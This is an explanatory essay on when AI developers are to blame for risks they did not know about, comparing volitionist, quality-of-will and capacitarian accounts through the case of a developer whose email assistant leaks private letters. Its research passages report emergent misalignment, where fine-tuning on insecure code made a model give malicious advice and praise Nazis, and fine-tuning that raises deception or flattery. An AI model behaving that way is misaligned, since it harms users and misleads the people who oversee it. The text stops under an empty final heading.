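# When AI developers are to blame for not knowing a risk: volitionist and quality-of-will accounts

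## What has to be decided when someone did not know

The epistemic condition on moral responsibility is what a person has to know, believe or be able to notice before others can fairly praise or blame her for what she does. Philosophers usually pair it with a control condition, which requires that she acted freely, and for a long time they thought the epistemic condition was the simpler of the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the last twenty years or so of debate have shown that it raises problems of its own, and some philosophers now argue that it makes far fewer people blameworthy than we ordinarily suppose.

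The condition matters for AI developers, meaning anyone who designs, trains, tests or releases an AI system. A developer may release a system with a failure mode (a particular way of going wrong) that she has never heard of, perhaps because nobody could have found it or perhaps because she never asked. If the system then harms someone, whether she deserves blame is a separate question from whether she did wrong, and blame depends a good deal on why she did not know.

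### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

An act can be wrong without the person who did it deserving blame. Gideon Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, gives the example of a kleptomaniac who steals a candy bar. She acts wrongly, and an onlooker may well feel indignant at first. Once the onlooker learns that she has a disorder that interferes with her self-control, it seems natural for the indignation to fade. Rosen does not insist that it must, but he thinks the fact that the question arises is enough to show that doing wrong is distinct from being responsible for it.

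Blame in this sense is a response to a person, typically resentment or indignation, and a blameworthy person is one who deserves it. Causing harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it is doubtful whether she is to blame for it. Deciding who is to blame also does not settle who should pay for the damage, since a court may order someone to pay even if nobody blames them.

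An excuse is a fact that removes or reduces blame for a wrong act. Rosen presumes that people are responsible for what they do, and he counts any fact that defeats this presumption in a particular case as an excuse. A justification shows instead that the act was not wrong. A man who knocks a woman off a treadmill to save her from a bullet has a justification. If he knocked her off because he mistook the treadmill's button for a light switch, he can offer only an excuse. Rosen adds that a blameless person may still feel bad about what happened, and perhaps should, like a careful driver who has injured a pedestrian through no fault of his own.

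### Why not knowing normally excuses

Ignorance is a familiar excuse. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2011) describes Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, thinking it is sugar. Poisoning someone is wrong, but if Anne is not to blame for her mistake, she seems not to be to blame for poisoning Bill either. If she is to blame for the mistake, most philosophers think her ignorance does not fully excuse her.

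Daniel Miller's *The Epistemic Condition* distinguishes two ways philosophers explain this excuse. Some say it is unfair to blame people for what nobody could reasonably have expected them to avoid, and nobody could reasonably expect Anne to hold back what she blamelessly takes for sugar. Others say blame is a response to how much a person cares about others, and putting what she takes for sugar in someone's coffee shows no lack of care. Both explanations excuse Anne, but they lead to different conclusions in harder cases.

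Not every gap in knowledge excuses a person. In Harman's variant of the story, Alice thinks her spoon is equally likely to hold cyanide or sugar, and she stirs the contents into Bob's coffee anyway. She does not know that it is cyanide, but she is plainly to blame for poisoning him, however she came to be unsure. Harman concludes that if anything excuses a person, it is a false belief that would make the act permissible if it were true, not merely the absence of a true belief.

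The excuse of ignorance does not require a person to have done everything possible to find out. Rosen's example is Ed, who strays onto private land while walking in the woods. If there were clear signs along the boundary and he negligently missed them, his ignorance is his own fault. If he watched for signs and still missed them, he is excused, even though he could have looked up the boundary at the municipal office before he set out. Rosen measures Ed against a person of ordinary prudence, who takes the normal precautions against harming others, and not against a person of maximal prudence, who takes every possible precaution. Much of the argument about developers will be about what the normal precautions are.

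Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, find little dispute that blameless ignorance of the facts excuses, but more debate over whether it also cancels the obligation, so that the person did nothing wrong and needs no excuse. Harman (2019), in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, addresses this by distinguishing two senses of "wrong". In Harman's example, Anne gives her sick husband what she has every reason to think is the cure, but it is poison. Her act is objectively wrong given the facts, but subjectively permissible given everything she believes. In the cases that follow, "wrong" has the objective sense, so someone who acts on a blameless mistake still acts wrongly but has an excuse.

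### Factual and moral ignorance

Anne lacks a true belief about a non-moral matter, what is on her spoon. This is factual ignorance, which Miller calls circumstantial ignorance. Moral ignorance is the lack of a true belief about what is wrong or what matters morally, and a person can have it while knowing all the relevant facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses one case to illustrate both factual and moral ignorance. John presses a button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. In one version, John thinks the button is a light switch. In the other, he knows what it does and even wants Mary to fall, but he grew up in a society so sexist that he sees nothing wrong with hurting her. In neither version does John believe he is doing wrong. In the first, he would presumably have seen the wrong at once if someone had told him what the button did,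 but in the second he already knows what it does and still doesn't see the wrong.

Philosophers disagree over whether moral ignorance excuses people in the way factual ignorance does. Mason (2015) imagines someone pulling a lever that works a puppy-killing device. Someone who had no way of knowing or suspecting this has a straightforward excuse, but people are much less ready to excuse someone who knew about the device and did not know that killing puppies was bad. Rosen thinks moral ignorance does excuse in some cases. He compares Ed with a Sumerian lord who owns slaves at a time when nobody around him objects to slavery, and who would have needed to be a moral genius to see that it was wrong. Rosen argues that if Ed's honest mistake about a boundary clears him, the lord's honest mistake about slavery should clear the lord. Harman holds instead that ancient slaveholders are blameworthy even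 if they thought about morality as much as anyone could ask and sincerely believed they were doing nothing wrong.

### Direct and derivative blame

A person may deserve blame for an act in its own right, or only because of something she did earlier. In an example of Rosen's, reported by Harman, a man goes berserk on a drug and destroys his hotel room. He does not deserve blame for the destruction taken by itself, but if he is to blame for having taken the drug, he may be to blame for the destruction too. Miller calls blame for one thing derivative when a person deserves it at least partly because she is blameworthy for something else, and direct otherwise. Working back from the later act to the earlier one is called "tracing" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*).

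When someone acts out of ignorance, the earlier act or omission is often a failure to find out. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act or omission that leaves the agent ignorant later a benighting act. The John who mistook the button for a light switch works at a fitness centre. He might have thrown away the operating booklet without reading it, never asked a colleague to show him round, or ignored a sign above the button that read "Caution: activates treadmill". Each of these would have been wrong for someone in his job. But a wrong act is not always blameworthy, so we have to ask again whether he had an excuse. He may have had no idea, for example, that he ought to read the booklet.

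Many philosophers who trace blame in this way also require that the later ignorance was a reasonably foreseeable result of the earlier act. Miller's doctor meets this requirement because he can foresee that if he does not check a patient's chart, he may miss a reason not to prescribe a drug and may harm her by prescribing it.

### The three rival tests

Philosophers who accept all these distinctions still disagree about what makes someone blameworthy when she did not know of the risk. Their main answers give three tests for whether to blame a developer whose system did harm.

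Volitionists, including Rosen in his later work, hold that a developer is blameworthy for a harm only if it traces back to something she did while consciously believing that it was wrong, all things considered. That act may be the release itself or an earlier choice that left her ignorant, such as skipping a check she believed she ought to make.

Quality-of-will theorists hold that the developer is blameworthy if she acted as she did because she cared too little about things that in fact matter morally, such as whether other people get hurt. On the version that Harman takes from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, she need not have thought she was doing anything wrong.

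Capacitarians hold that a developer can be blameworthy for a risk she never thought of if she should have been aware of it and could have been. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Fernando Rudy takes "could" to mean that she had the necessary mental abilities, such as remembering and noticing, and a fair opportunity to use them.

### Mara's email assistant

Miller tells one story several times to show that small changes to it can change whether its main character seems to be to blame. Tamias keeps the books for a shipping company, and his work helps to hide the company's human trafficking. In one version, nothing he sees at work gives any hint of this, and he seems blameless. In another, he notices some odd entries in his spreadsheets, wonders whether the company is smuggling something, and pushes the thought out of his mind. He still does not know about the trafficking, but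 he now seems blameworthy, though perhaps less so than if he had known.

A similar case can be told about an invented developer, Mara, who designs an assistant that can read and send customers' email. She alone decides when to release it, so the case avoids the separate problem of how to divide blame within a company. After the release, the assistant sends private messages to strangers. For example, when one customer asks it to write to a plumber she has never met, it also sends the plumber her letters to her doctor. Mara never knew that the assistant could do this. Later sections refer to the five versions of her story by number.

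1. Mara has planned a test that would show which messages the assistant sends and to whom. The launch is close, and she skips it. As she does so she thinks that releasing the assistant untested is wrong, all things considered, and that she may be missing something that will hurt her customers. She releases it anyway.
2. Mara never asks what the assistant might do with private messages. It does not strike her that she is doing anything wrong. Only the launch matters to her, and what happens to customers afterwards does not interest her enough for the question to come up.
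3. Mara cares about the people who will use the assistant, and on earlier projects she has asked questions of just this kind. This time she is overloaded with work, and the question does not occur to her. At no point does she decide against asking it.
4. Nobody in Mara's trade asks what an assistant might do with the mail it can read, and she does not ask either. She sincerely believes that harms of this sort are not a developer's concern.
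5. Mara asks what could go wrong and tests the assistant carefully before she releases it. The tests turn up nothing, because the failure comes about in a way that nobody in the field has foreseen.

The customers suffer the same harm in every version, and Mara is always factually ignorant, since she lacks a true belief about how her system will behave. She is also morally ignorant in version 4, the only version where she thinks such harms are not a developer's concern. This moral mistake helps explain the factual one, because she does not look for a danger she believes someone else should prevent. If she is to blame in version 4, it may be for releasing the system, for failing to ask, or for her moral belief, and the theories differ over which of these a person can be directly to blame for.

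In version 1, the skipped test is an obvious candidate for a benighting act. Version 5 has no such candidate, and the release is wrong only in Harman's objective sense, as it was wrong for Anne to give her husband the poison. Version 3 leaves open how heavy the load was. That will matter to capacitarians because, on Rudy's account, extreme exhaustion can deprive a person of a fair opportunity to notice what she otherwise would have.

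Real developers may fit more than one version. Someone who skips a test with a guilty conscience may also work in a field where hardly anyone tests, and a person can be both overloaded and indifferent.

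## Establishing what the developer did not know

Before anyone can apply one of the three tests, they have to settle exactly what the developer did not know, when, and how they can tell. "Mara didn't know the assistant was unsafe" is too broad. She may not have known that the assistant would send a plumber the letters one customer had written to her doctor. She may not have known that an assistant with access to someone's mail can pass it to the wrong person. Or she may not have known that careless software can hurt the people who use it, though hardly any adult lacks that belief. Ignorance of the specific error may excuse her even if ignorance of the more general danger does not.

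Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, use the philosopher Rik Peels's list of four things a person may not know when she fails to meet an obligation: that she has the obligation, that she is able to meet it, how to meet it, or what will happen if she doesn't. A developer can see a danger and still not know how to guard against it. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents (systems that use tools and carry out tasks with some independence) and found that they lacked reliable ways to check whether their safeguards worked.

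Peels also classifies ignorance by the person's attitude to the truth she missed. She may have believed it was false (disbelieving ignorance), considered it and suspended judgment (suspending ignorance), or never considered it (deep ignorance). He adds a fourth case, in which someone believes the truth on grounds too weak to count as knowledge, such as a developer who correctly believes that her system leaks but only because of a baseless rumour. He argues that only disbelieving and deep ignorance can excuse someone fully. In one of his examples, a man has heard on the news that a maniac is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood. He notices that his chocolate bar is open and gives it to his daughter anyway. If it is poisoned, he is to blame, though less than if he had known.

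Mara's attitude varies in the same way. In version 5 she believes, after careful tests, that the assistant is safe. In version 1 she suspects that she is missing something, and in versions 2 to 4 she never considers whether it is safe. The theories disagree about whether never having considered a danger excuses someone who ought to have considered it, so at this stage an investigator should record only which attitude she had.

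### Four states of not knowing

A developer's attitude does not show how close the knowledge was to her. For that, it helps to separate four states.

A failure mode may be known in the field but not to the developer. One of the IBM developers, whose agent handled bank transactions, stressed the need to protect every step from prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in the text that an agent reads. A newcomer to agents might never have come across the term or the problem.

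The developer may have the evidence and never put it together. A customer's complaint, an odd test result and a line in a log can each look harmless, although anyone who read them side by side would see the failure.

The developer may never have considered whether the risk existed. In that case, she has no evidence about it because it did not occur to her to look.

Finally, perhaps nobody had foreseen the failure mode, in which case no amount of reading would have warned her, though a test might have.

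These states can overlap, because some describe the field and others describe the developer. A developer who never raised a question may have missed a danger that every colleague could have told her about, or one that no one had thought of. An investigator therefore has to look at both the developer's records and what other people knew at the time.

### What practitioners know and foresaw

Surveys give a rough idea of how common some of these states are. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with several concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

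One concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and among academics the share was 70%. The overall share was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that have become more capable than people) and 33% for the alignment problem itself (the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests). Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

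These figures probably overstate how many experts were ignorant of the dangers themselves. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI systems, so some respondents accepted much of the idea without knowing its name. But only about one person in ten answered, and Field suspects that people already interested in safety were more likely to. If so, unfamiliarity with the terms is more common in the field than in the sample. The concepts are also very different from the failure modes of an email assistant.

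The interviews by Lee and colleagues are closer to Mara's work. Fourteen of the 35 developers raised the risk that an agent might leak intellectual property or personal information, and ten raised attacks on the tools and data their agents could reach. Nine described agents as too new for their organisations to have established guidance or expertise, and one of them had found "zero resources available". These figures count only the people who brought up a theme in an interview of about an hour, so the 21 who did not mention leaks may well have known about them. Everyone in the study had worked on reducing risks in some way, so the sample left out developers who never think about risk, and how many of those there are is what we would most like to know.

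Public documents don't establish what a developer did not know. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 deployed agents, and the developers of 25 of them disclose no internal safety results. Some of those developers may have investigated the relevant risks and kept the findings private.

The closest study of evidence that a developer holds but does not put together is about training data. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, and occasionally this makes the model misbehave in ways they did not intend. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether anyone could predict this from the data alone. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular failure mode, such as deception or flattery. They scored the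 forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the failure appeared than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5.

Leading AI models that saw 100 training examples and answered directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues then had an AI auditor search the dataset for corrupting patterns. They combined its ratings with how often the failure mode had appeared after other training runs and how often the model already misbehaved before training. This method scored 0.80 on models stronger than any it had learned from. The data therefore held much information that a quick look did not reveal. A developer could read the dataset and see nothing wrong, which weakens the charge that "she had the dataset in front of her". The study is a limited guide to what people could have known, because it measured misbehaviour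 with multiple-choice questions and nobody could have used its method before September 2026.

Emergent misalignment is the clearest candidate for a failure that nobody foresaw. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with security holes that it did not disclose to the user. The model then gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the team discovered this by accident. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said he was not aware of any theory or argument that had predicted it. The team had also run what he called "a little survey", asking people to predict the outcome without telling them that it was surprising, and the respondents did not expect it.

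Asking people beforehand is a good design because hindsight cannot affect their answers. But Evans did not say how many people the team asked, who they were or how far off their predictions were, so the survey supports "most people they asked were surprised" better than "nobody could have known". The effect was also intermittent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports misaligned answers 6% of the time on the 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance, compared with 20% on the questions they selected, and attributes the difference to selection.

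A developer who fine-tuned a model on flawed code in 2024 was unaware of a risk that apparently nobody knew about. One who did the same in 2026 had missed a public result that other people in her field had published many papers about.

### Knowing the risk and thinking it does not matter

A developer who knows about a risk may still do nothing about it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use AI coding agents but do not necessarily build AI systems. An agent may ask the developer for permission to run a command or read a file, for example. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This is only an association. For example, people who use agents heavily might both hear more about incidents and approve more requests.

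Someone who knows of a risk may ignore it for several reasons. She may think it is too small to bother with, which is a factual belief and may be mistaken. She may think the harm is real but does not count, or is someone else's business, and if she is wrong she is morally ignorant. Or she may fail to act even though she thinks she should, in which case she is not ignorant of anything relevant.

Some remarks in the IBM interviews could fit moral ignorance. Fifteen of the 35 developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their responsibility. One called himself "the tech guy" and said that regulatory matters were "not really my concern". Another said that if the tool worked badly, the office worker using it was to blame. These remarks do not settle the matter, because a company may have assigned a risk to another team, in which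 case a developer who leaves it to them makes no moral mistake.

Factual and moral beliefs are also easy to confuse. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence "is too far away to be worth worrying about", which combines a forecast with a judgment about what deserves concern. One way to separate the two is to ask how the person would react if she learned that the harm was likely. Her mistake was about the facts if she would see at once that she had to do something, but at least partly moral if she would be unconcerned. Mara in version 4 would probably be unconcerned at first.

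### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that investigators of AI harms will often find that nobody could have known. Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argues that manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products, but a machine that learns can act in ways its manufacturer can neither foresee nor control, so it is hard to hold her responsible for them. The machine cannot take the responsibility either, so society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) interprets Matthias as claiming that predicting the machine's behaviour is impossible in principle, so a more careful manufacturer could not predict it either.

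*The Accountability Horizon* contrasts this "fatalist" view with a "deflationist" one, which holds that the gap is no real problem because existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. According to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), the gap covers several kinds of responsibility, including blame and public accountability for harm, so the two sides may be partly talking about different things. Deflationists could be right about institutions, which can make a company pay, while the question of who is to blame stays open.

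A developer can foresee a general kind of harm even when she cannot foresee the particular event. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that people are responsible for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did. If a machine you have never heard of kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, you are not to blame for the death. But if you throw a rock at someone's head, you can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. Trusilo and Danks apply this to civilian AI systems that people later use in armed conflict. Developers can foresee that this will happen without knowing who will do it or how, and they bear some responsibility unless they take steps to make it less likely.

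Trusilo and Danks admit that they have no precise account of what is "reasonably" foreseeable. Their case is also easier than Matthias's. Putting a civilian system to military use is familiar, and the system may work just as its developers intended, whereas Matthias worries about a machine whose own behaviour surprises everyone.

Still, the reply seems to apply to at least some of the cases that worry him. One developer in the study by Lee and colleagues described a rule for an agent with access to both a confidential sales database and Google Search, which was not approved to receive that data. The rule was that the agent must never use the two together. Writing it did not require predicting which request would lead the agent to leak which figures. Mara could have adopted a similar rule that kept the assistant from opening old mail while writing to a new address. Matthias may be right that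 no one could have predicted the plumber and the letters, but someone who saw only the general danger could have prevented the harm.

The reply is weaker where even the general kind of harm was hard to foresee. Emergent misalignment is an intermediate case. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues for the finding that fine-tuning on any narrow subject can weaken a model's alignment. A well-read developer could therefore have known in 2024 that further training might make her model less safe, without having any reason to expect that training it on insecure code would lead it to praise Nazis. Whether knowing the general risk is enough to make her responsible for that outcome depends on how specific foresight has to be.

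### How specific foresight has to be

Philosophers disagree about how specific a person's foresight must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the example of John and the treadmill. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think the relevant belief must be about exactly the kind of event that occurred, in this case that Mary would or might break her arm. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think a more general belief is enough, such as that someone would or might be harmed. The four also disagree about whether John must actually have had the belief. Zimmerman thinks he must, while Vargas, Fischer and Tognazzini ask what he could reasonably have foreseen.

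Both positions have problems at the extremes. If blame requires foresight that closely matches the event, a developer who knew that her assistant leaked mail could plead that she never imagined it reaching a plumber. Defenders of the specific view can answer that the relevant kind of event is "private letters reach a stranger" and that the plumber is a mere detail. But then the two sides are partly disagreeing about how finely to sort events into kinds. If blame requires only foreseeing that someone might be harmed, almost everyone who releases a product meets that requirement, including Mara in version 5. Defenders of the general view can answer that foresight is only one condition of blame, and that Mara took every precaution anyone could fairly ask of her.

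Courts have faced a similar question about liability. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) discusses United Novelty Co. v. Daniels, a 1949 American case known as the "flaming rat case". A young man was cleaning a machine with gasoline in a room with an open-flame gas heater. A rat ran out, caught fire at the heater and ran back to the machine, which exploded and killed him. Nobody could have foreseen the rat, but the court held the employer liable because an explosion is what one should expect from gasoline near a flame. The case concerns compensation rather than blame, but the reasoning is close to Fischer and Tognazzini's.

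An investigator does not have to settle the dispute if she describes the harm just specifically enough that a developer who foresaw it would have known what precaution to take. For example, a developer who foresaw that the assistant might show one person's mail to another would know to limit what it can read. Foreseeing only that "something might go wrong" would not help her choose a precaution. The investigator should also record the narrower description, because someone who holds the specific view will want to use it.

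### Questions to answer before applying a theory

1. What happened, described both as a particular event and as a kind of harm?
2. Which of these did the developer fail to foresee, and on what date did she act?
3. Had anyone described the failure mode by then, and would a person in her job normally have come across it?
4. What evidence did she already have, and how much work would it have taken to see what it meant?
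5. Did she believe the system was safe, have doubts about it, or never consider the matter?
6. Did she know of the risk and think that it was unimportant or someone else's concern?
7. Which test or safeguard would have revealed or prevented the harm, and did she know of it?
8. What supports each of these answers? Messages, test plans and logs from the time are better evidence than what she or her critics remember afterwards.

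Anyone can foresee that a car with worn brakes may crash, even though nobody can say when or where. The most common mistake is to call a risk unforeseeable because such details are unpredictable. It is also a mistake to call a risk unforeseeable because nobody foresaw it, since a whole field may have overlooked something that a simple test would have shown.

Other mistakes make the developer look worse than she was. People may judge a release from 2024 by papers that came out in 2026, or take her unfamiliarity with a technical term for ignorance of the danger it names. They may also assume she knew everything her company knew. One of the IBM developers worked on an agent that several teams had built in parts. In a system like that, one team can have evidence of a flaw that the team making the release has never seen.

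## Looking for a choice the developer knew was wrong

Volitionists work backwards from the harm. They ask whether the developer believed, when she released the system, that she was doing wrong. If she did not, they ask the same about whatever left her ignorant, and so on until they find a choice she knew was wrong or have nothing earlier to examine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the argument behind this procedure to Michael Zimmerman, who published it in 1997. Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy later gave their own versions. All three draw on the idea of a benighting act, an act that causes the ignorance behind a later wrong. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Smith asked whether someone who does wrong out of blameworthy ignorance deserves blame for the wrongful act as well as for the benighting act. Volitionists also ask what makes someone blameworthy for the benighting act.

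### Working back from the harm

In Rosen's example, as Rudy reports it, a surgeon orders type B blood for a patient whose blood is type A. Standard practice requires her to double-check the patient's chart just before the operation, and she has the wrong type in mind only because she neglected to do so.

The surgeon did not know that she was ordering the wrong blood, so on the volitionist view she is to blame for harming the patient only if she is to blame for not knowing. But she cannot come to know the blood type just by deciding to. Volitionists accept doxastic involuntarism, the thesis that we have no direct control over our beliefs. She can control whether she opens the chart, though. So she is to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for something she could control that led to it, such as skipping the check.

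Skipping the check was wrong, because a surgeon has a duty to inform herself before she operates. Volitionists decide whether she is to blame for skipping it by the same standard they apply to any other act. If she skipped it while thinking that she ought to do it, they have found the choice they were looking for, and she is to blame for that choice and, through it, for her ignorance and the harm.

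More likely, the check slipped her mind. In that case she skipped it out of ignorance too, and volitionists have to ask whether she is to blame for that ignorance. Suppose she is forgetful and ought to have asked a colleague to remind her. If she knew this and didn't bother, she is to blame for everything that followed from it. If asking never occurred to her either, volitionists look for an earlier precaution she ought to have taken. Once there is no earlier one, they conclude that she is blameless for the whole sequence, including the harm to her patient.

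Rosen concludes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act". An akratic act goes against the person's own judgment, at the time, of what she ought to do. Zimmerman calls his version of the conclusion the origination thesis and, according to Philosophy News, describes it as "pretty radical".

If this regress argument is right, fewer people are to blame than Rosen thought in 1999, when he held that negligence was enough to make Ed, the walker who strays onto private land, at fault. Ed would be at fault only if he knew at some point that he ought to be watching for signs, or taking some other precaution, and chose not to.

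### The four theses and the reasons for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the argument down into four theses:

1. A person is to blame for a wrong act done out of ignorance only if, and because, she is to blame for the ignorance.
2. She is to blame for the ignorance only if it resulted from a benighting act that she did in full awareness.
3. Full awareness requires a conscious belief, at the time of the act, that the act is wrong overall.
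4. All this applies to moral ignorance as well as to factual ignorance.

The thesis that blame for an ignorant act derives from blame for the ignorance rests partly on intuitions about cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pilot who starts to take off without releasing the gust lock, which holds a parked plane's control surfaces still. If she doesn't know that the lock is on, whether we blame her seems to depend on whether she is to blame for not knowing. Volitionists also appeal to control, since a person cannot deliberately avoid a wrong that she doesn't see. Yates (2025), in *Culpable Ignorance and Causal Deviance*, disputes the thesis for some cases in which nobody could have foreseen how the ignorance would lead to the wrongdoing, arguing that the wrongdoer can be to blame for reasons that don't involve blameworthy ignorance.

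Philosophers also disagree about how much blame carries over to the later act. Suppose Mara skips a test on Monday, believing this to be wrong, has forgotten it by Friday, and then releases the assistant with a clear conscience. Smith distinguishes a Conservative position, on which her ignorance on Friday is no excuse, a Moderate one, on which it is a partial excuse, and a Liberal one, on which it fully excuses the release and she is to blame only for what she did on Monday. In 1983 she argued that Conservatives and Moderates have to accept moral luck, meaning that how much blame a person deserves can depend on how her choice happens to turn out. She now thinks that no available argument, including the appeal to moral luck, fully supports them. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, points out that Rosen grants for the sake of his argument that blameworthy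 ignorance does not excuse.

Doxastic involuntarism supports the thesis that blame for ignorance comes from an earlier act. The philosopher James Montmarquet objects that we directly control how carefully we form our beliefs, and so control the beliefs themselves, just as someone whistling with care controls both the care and the whistling. Zimmerman replies that whistling is an action, whereas believing is a state that may result from taking care. Even if Montmarquet is right, his objection applies only where a developer formed a belief carelessly. In versions 2 to 4 of her story, Mara has formed no belief about what the assistant might do with private messages, and people cannot decide to think of a question that has not occurred to them.

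Zimmerman argues that a person is to blame only if she consciously believes she is doing wrong. On his view, this belief must play a role in her reason for acting. It can't do so if it is not in her mind when she acts, because she then can't intend either to heed it or to defy it. Critics reply that background beliefs can influence what we do, and some think a suspicion of wrongdoing is enough for blame.

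The developer must also believe that the act is wrong overall, which excludes more people than it may seem to. In Rosen's 1999 notes, Bonnie takes a cab that has pulled over for a parent waiting in the rain with two children. When the parent confronts her a week later, she says she knew she had no right to the cab, but decided that the family's interests "just didn't count for much in the circumstances". Rosen suggests that Bonnie's lack of concern is itself a kind of ignorance, because she doesn't realise that other people's rights and welfare matter a great deal. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), he tentatively proposes that ignorance of what one has most reason to do excuses in the same way as any other ignorance. A developer who thinks "this is unfair to my customers, but my career comes first" has therefore not acted akratically.

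Volitionists treat moral and factual ignorance alike because they think both excuse for the same reason. Rosen says it depends on whether a person had a duty to know, and that she has a duty to know much less than she could in principle. He points out that mathematicians were not at fault for failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had found a proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this parity thesis to the German policemen who shot Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942. Volitionists would not blame policemen who did not know the massacre was wrong, unless they were to blame for not knowing. Many philosophers think an argument that may excuse such people must have gone wrong somewhere.

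### Applying the test to Mara

Volitionists blame Mara in version 1 because she believes she should not release the assistant untested, even though she does not know about its fault. Zimmerman would blame her even if the assistant had turned out to be harmless, because he thinks it is enough that a person believes she is doing wrong. It is less clear that he would blame her for the letters reaching the plumber, since he requires specific foresight and Mara thought only that something might hurt her customers.

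In version 2, where Mara is interested only in the launch, volitionists excuse her unless they find an earlier choice that she knew was wrong. Her indifference does not count, because she never chose it believing it was wrong. An investigator could ask whether a colleague once urged her to consult a privacy specialist, and whether she agreed that she should but didn't.

In version 3, the investigator would ask how Mara came to be overloaded. Perhaps she took on another project while believing she should refuse it because she would start to miss things. If she took it on in good faith, or had no say, she has an excuse.

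In version 4, Mara's ignorance is partly moral, but this makes no difference to volitionists. They would ask whether she ever deliberately avoided a challenge to her view of what a developer should be concerned about while thinking she ought to face it. For example, she might have put down an article about leaks because reading it might oblige her to change her plans. If nobody ever challenged her view, it is hard to see when she could have made such a choice.

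Volitionists count a choice that Mara knew was wrong only if it led to the ignorance in question and, as Rudy notes, she believed at the time that it probably would. Suppose she skipped a compulsory security course because it bored her, although she knew she ought to go. If she realised the course would have taught her about leaks, this may be the choice volitionists are looking for. Skipping a course about locking the office at night would not count, because it has nothing to do with the harm.

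Version 5 is the easiest case for them, because Mara neglected no duty to which they could trace the harm.

### When a rushed launch seems justified

Now suppose Mara does think about the test and decides against it. She believes a rival is about to launch a much less careful assistant, and that her customers will be better off if hers comes out first. She sincerely concludes that skipping the test is right. She is mistaken, and the assistant leaks letters just as before.

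This Mara considered the precaution that would have prevented the harm, but she did not act akratically, because she did what she judged she ought to do. Volitionists would therefore excuse her unless she is to blame for her mistaken judgment. This holds whether her mistake was factual (the rival was nowhere near launching) or moral (competition didn't justify the risk to her customers).

*Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism*, by Gunnar Björnsson, gives an example with the same structure, Wrongheaded Vera. Vera knows there may be a vase outside a museum door, but she thinks she is entitled to risk damaging it, because if the museum puts fragile things there, it shouldn't be her problem. She seems blameworthy at first glance, since her view is self-serving and gives too little weight to the damage she might do. But if blame has to go back to an akratic act, she is to blame only if she earlier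 risked reaching a wrong moral conclusion while believing that the risk was unjustifiable. Mara might have done this by discussing the launch only with a colleague she knew would agree with her, while thinking she ought to ask someone more critical.

For volitionists, how long Mara thought about her decision makes little difference. Rosen says that if Truman was wrong to order the bombing of Hiroshima, but believed it was right after thoroughly reviewing the considerations on both sides, he would not be morally responsible for the wrong he did. Mara may have thought for ten minutes. Perhaps she should have taken longer, but volitionists would still excuse her unless she believed that ten minutes was too little, or was to blame for not realising it.

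People under pressure may also change their minds about what is right. FitzPatrick cites Eric Poehlman, a scientist at the University of Vermont who committed research fraud. Poehlman told a court that altering data had come to seem the right thing to do, because the people in his lab depended on him to win the grants that paid their salaries. If that was true, he was not acting against his judgment when he altered the data. Similarly, a developer could think at a Monday meeting that a launch would be wrong, and by the release on Friday think that saving her team's jobs justifies it.

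Only the developer's judgment when she made the choice counts, whatever she says later. FitzPatrick observes that people often find it less embarrassing to plead confusion than to admit they knew better.

### Why so little blame may be left

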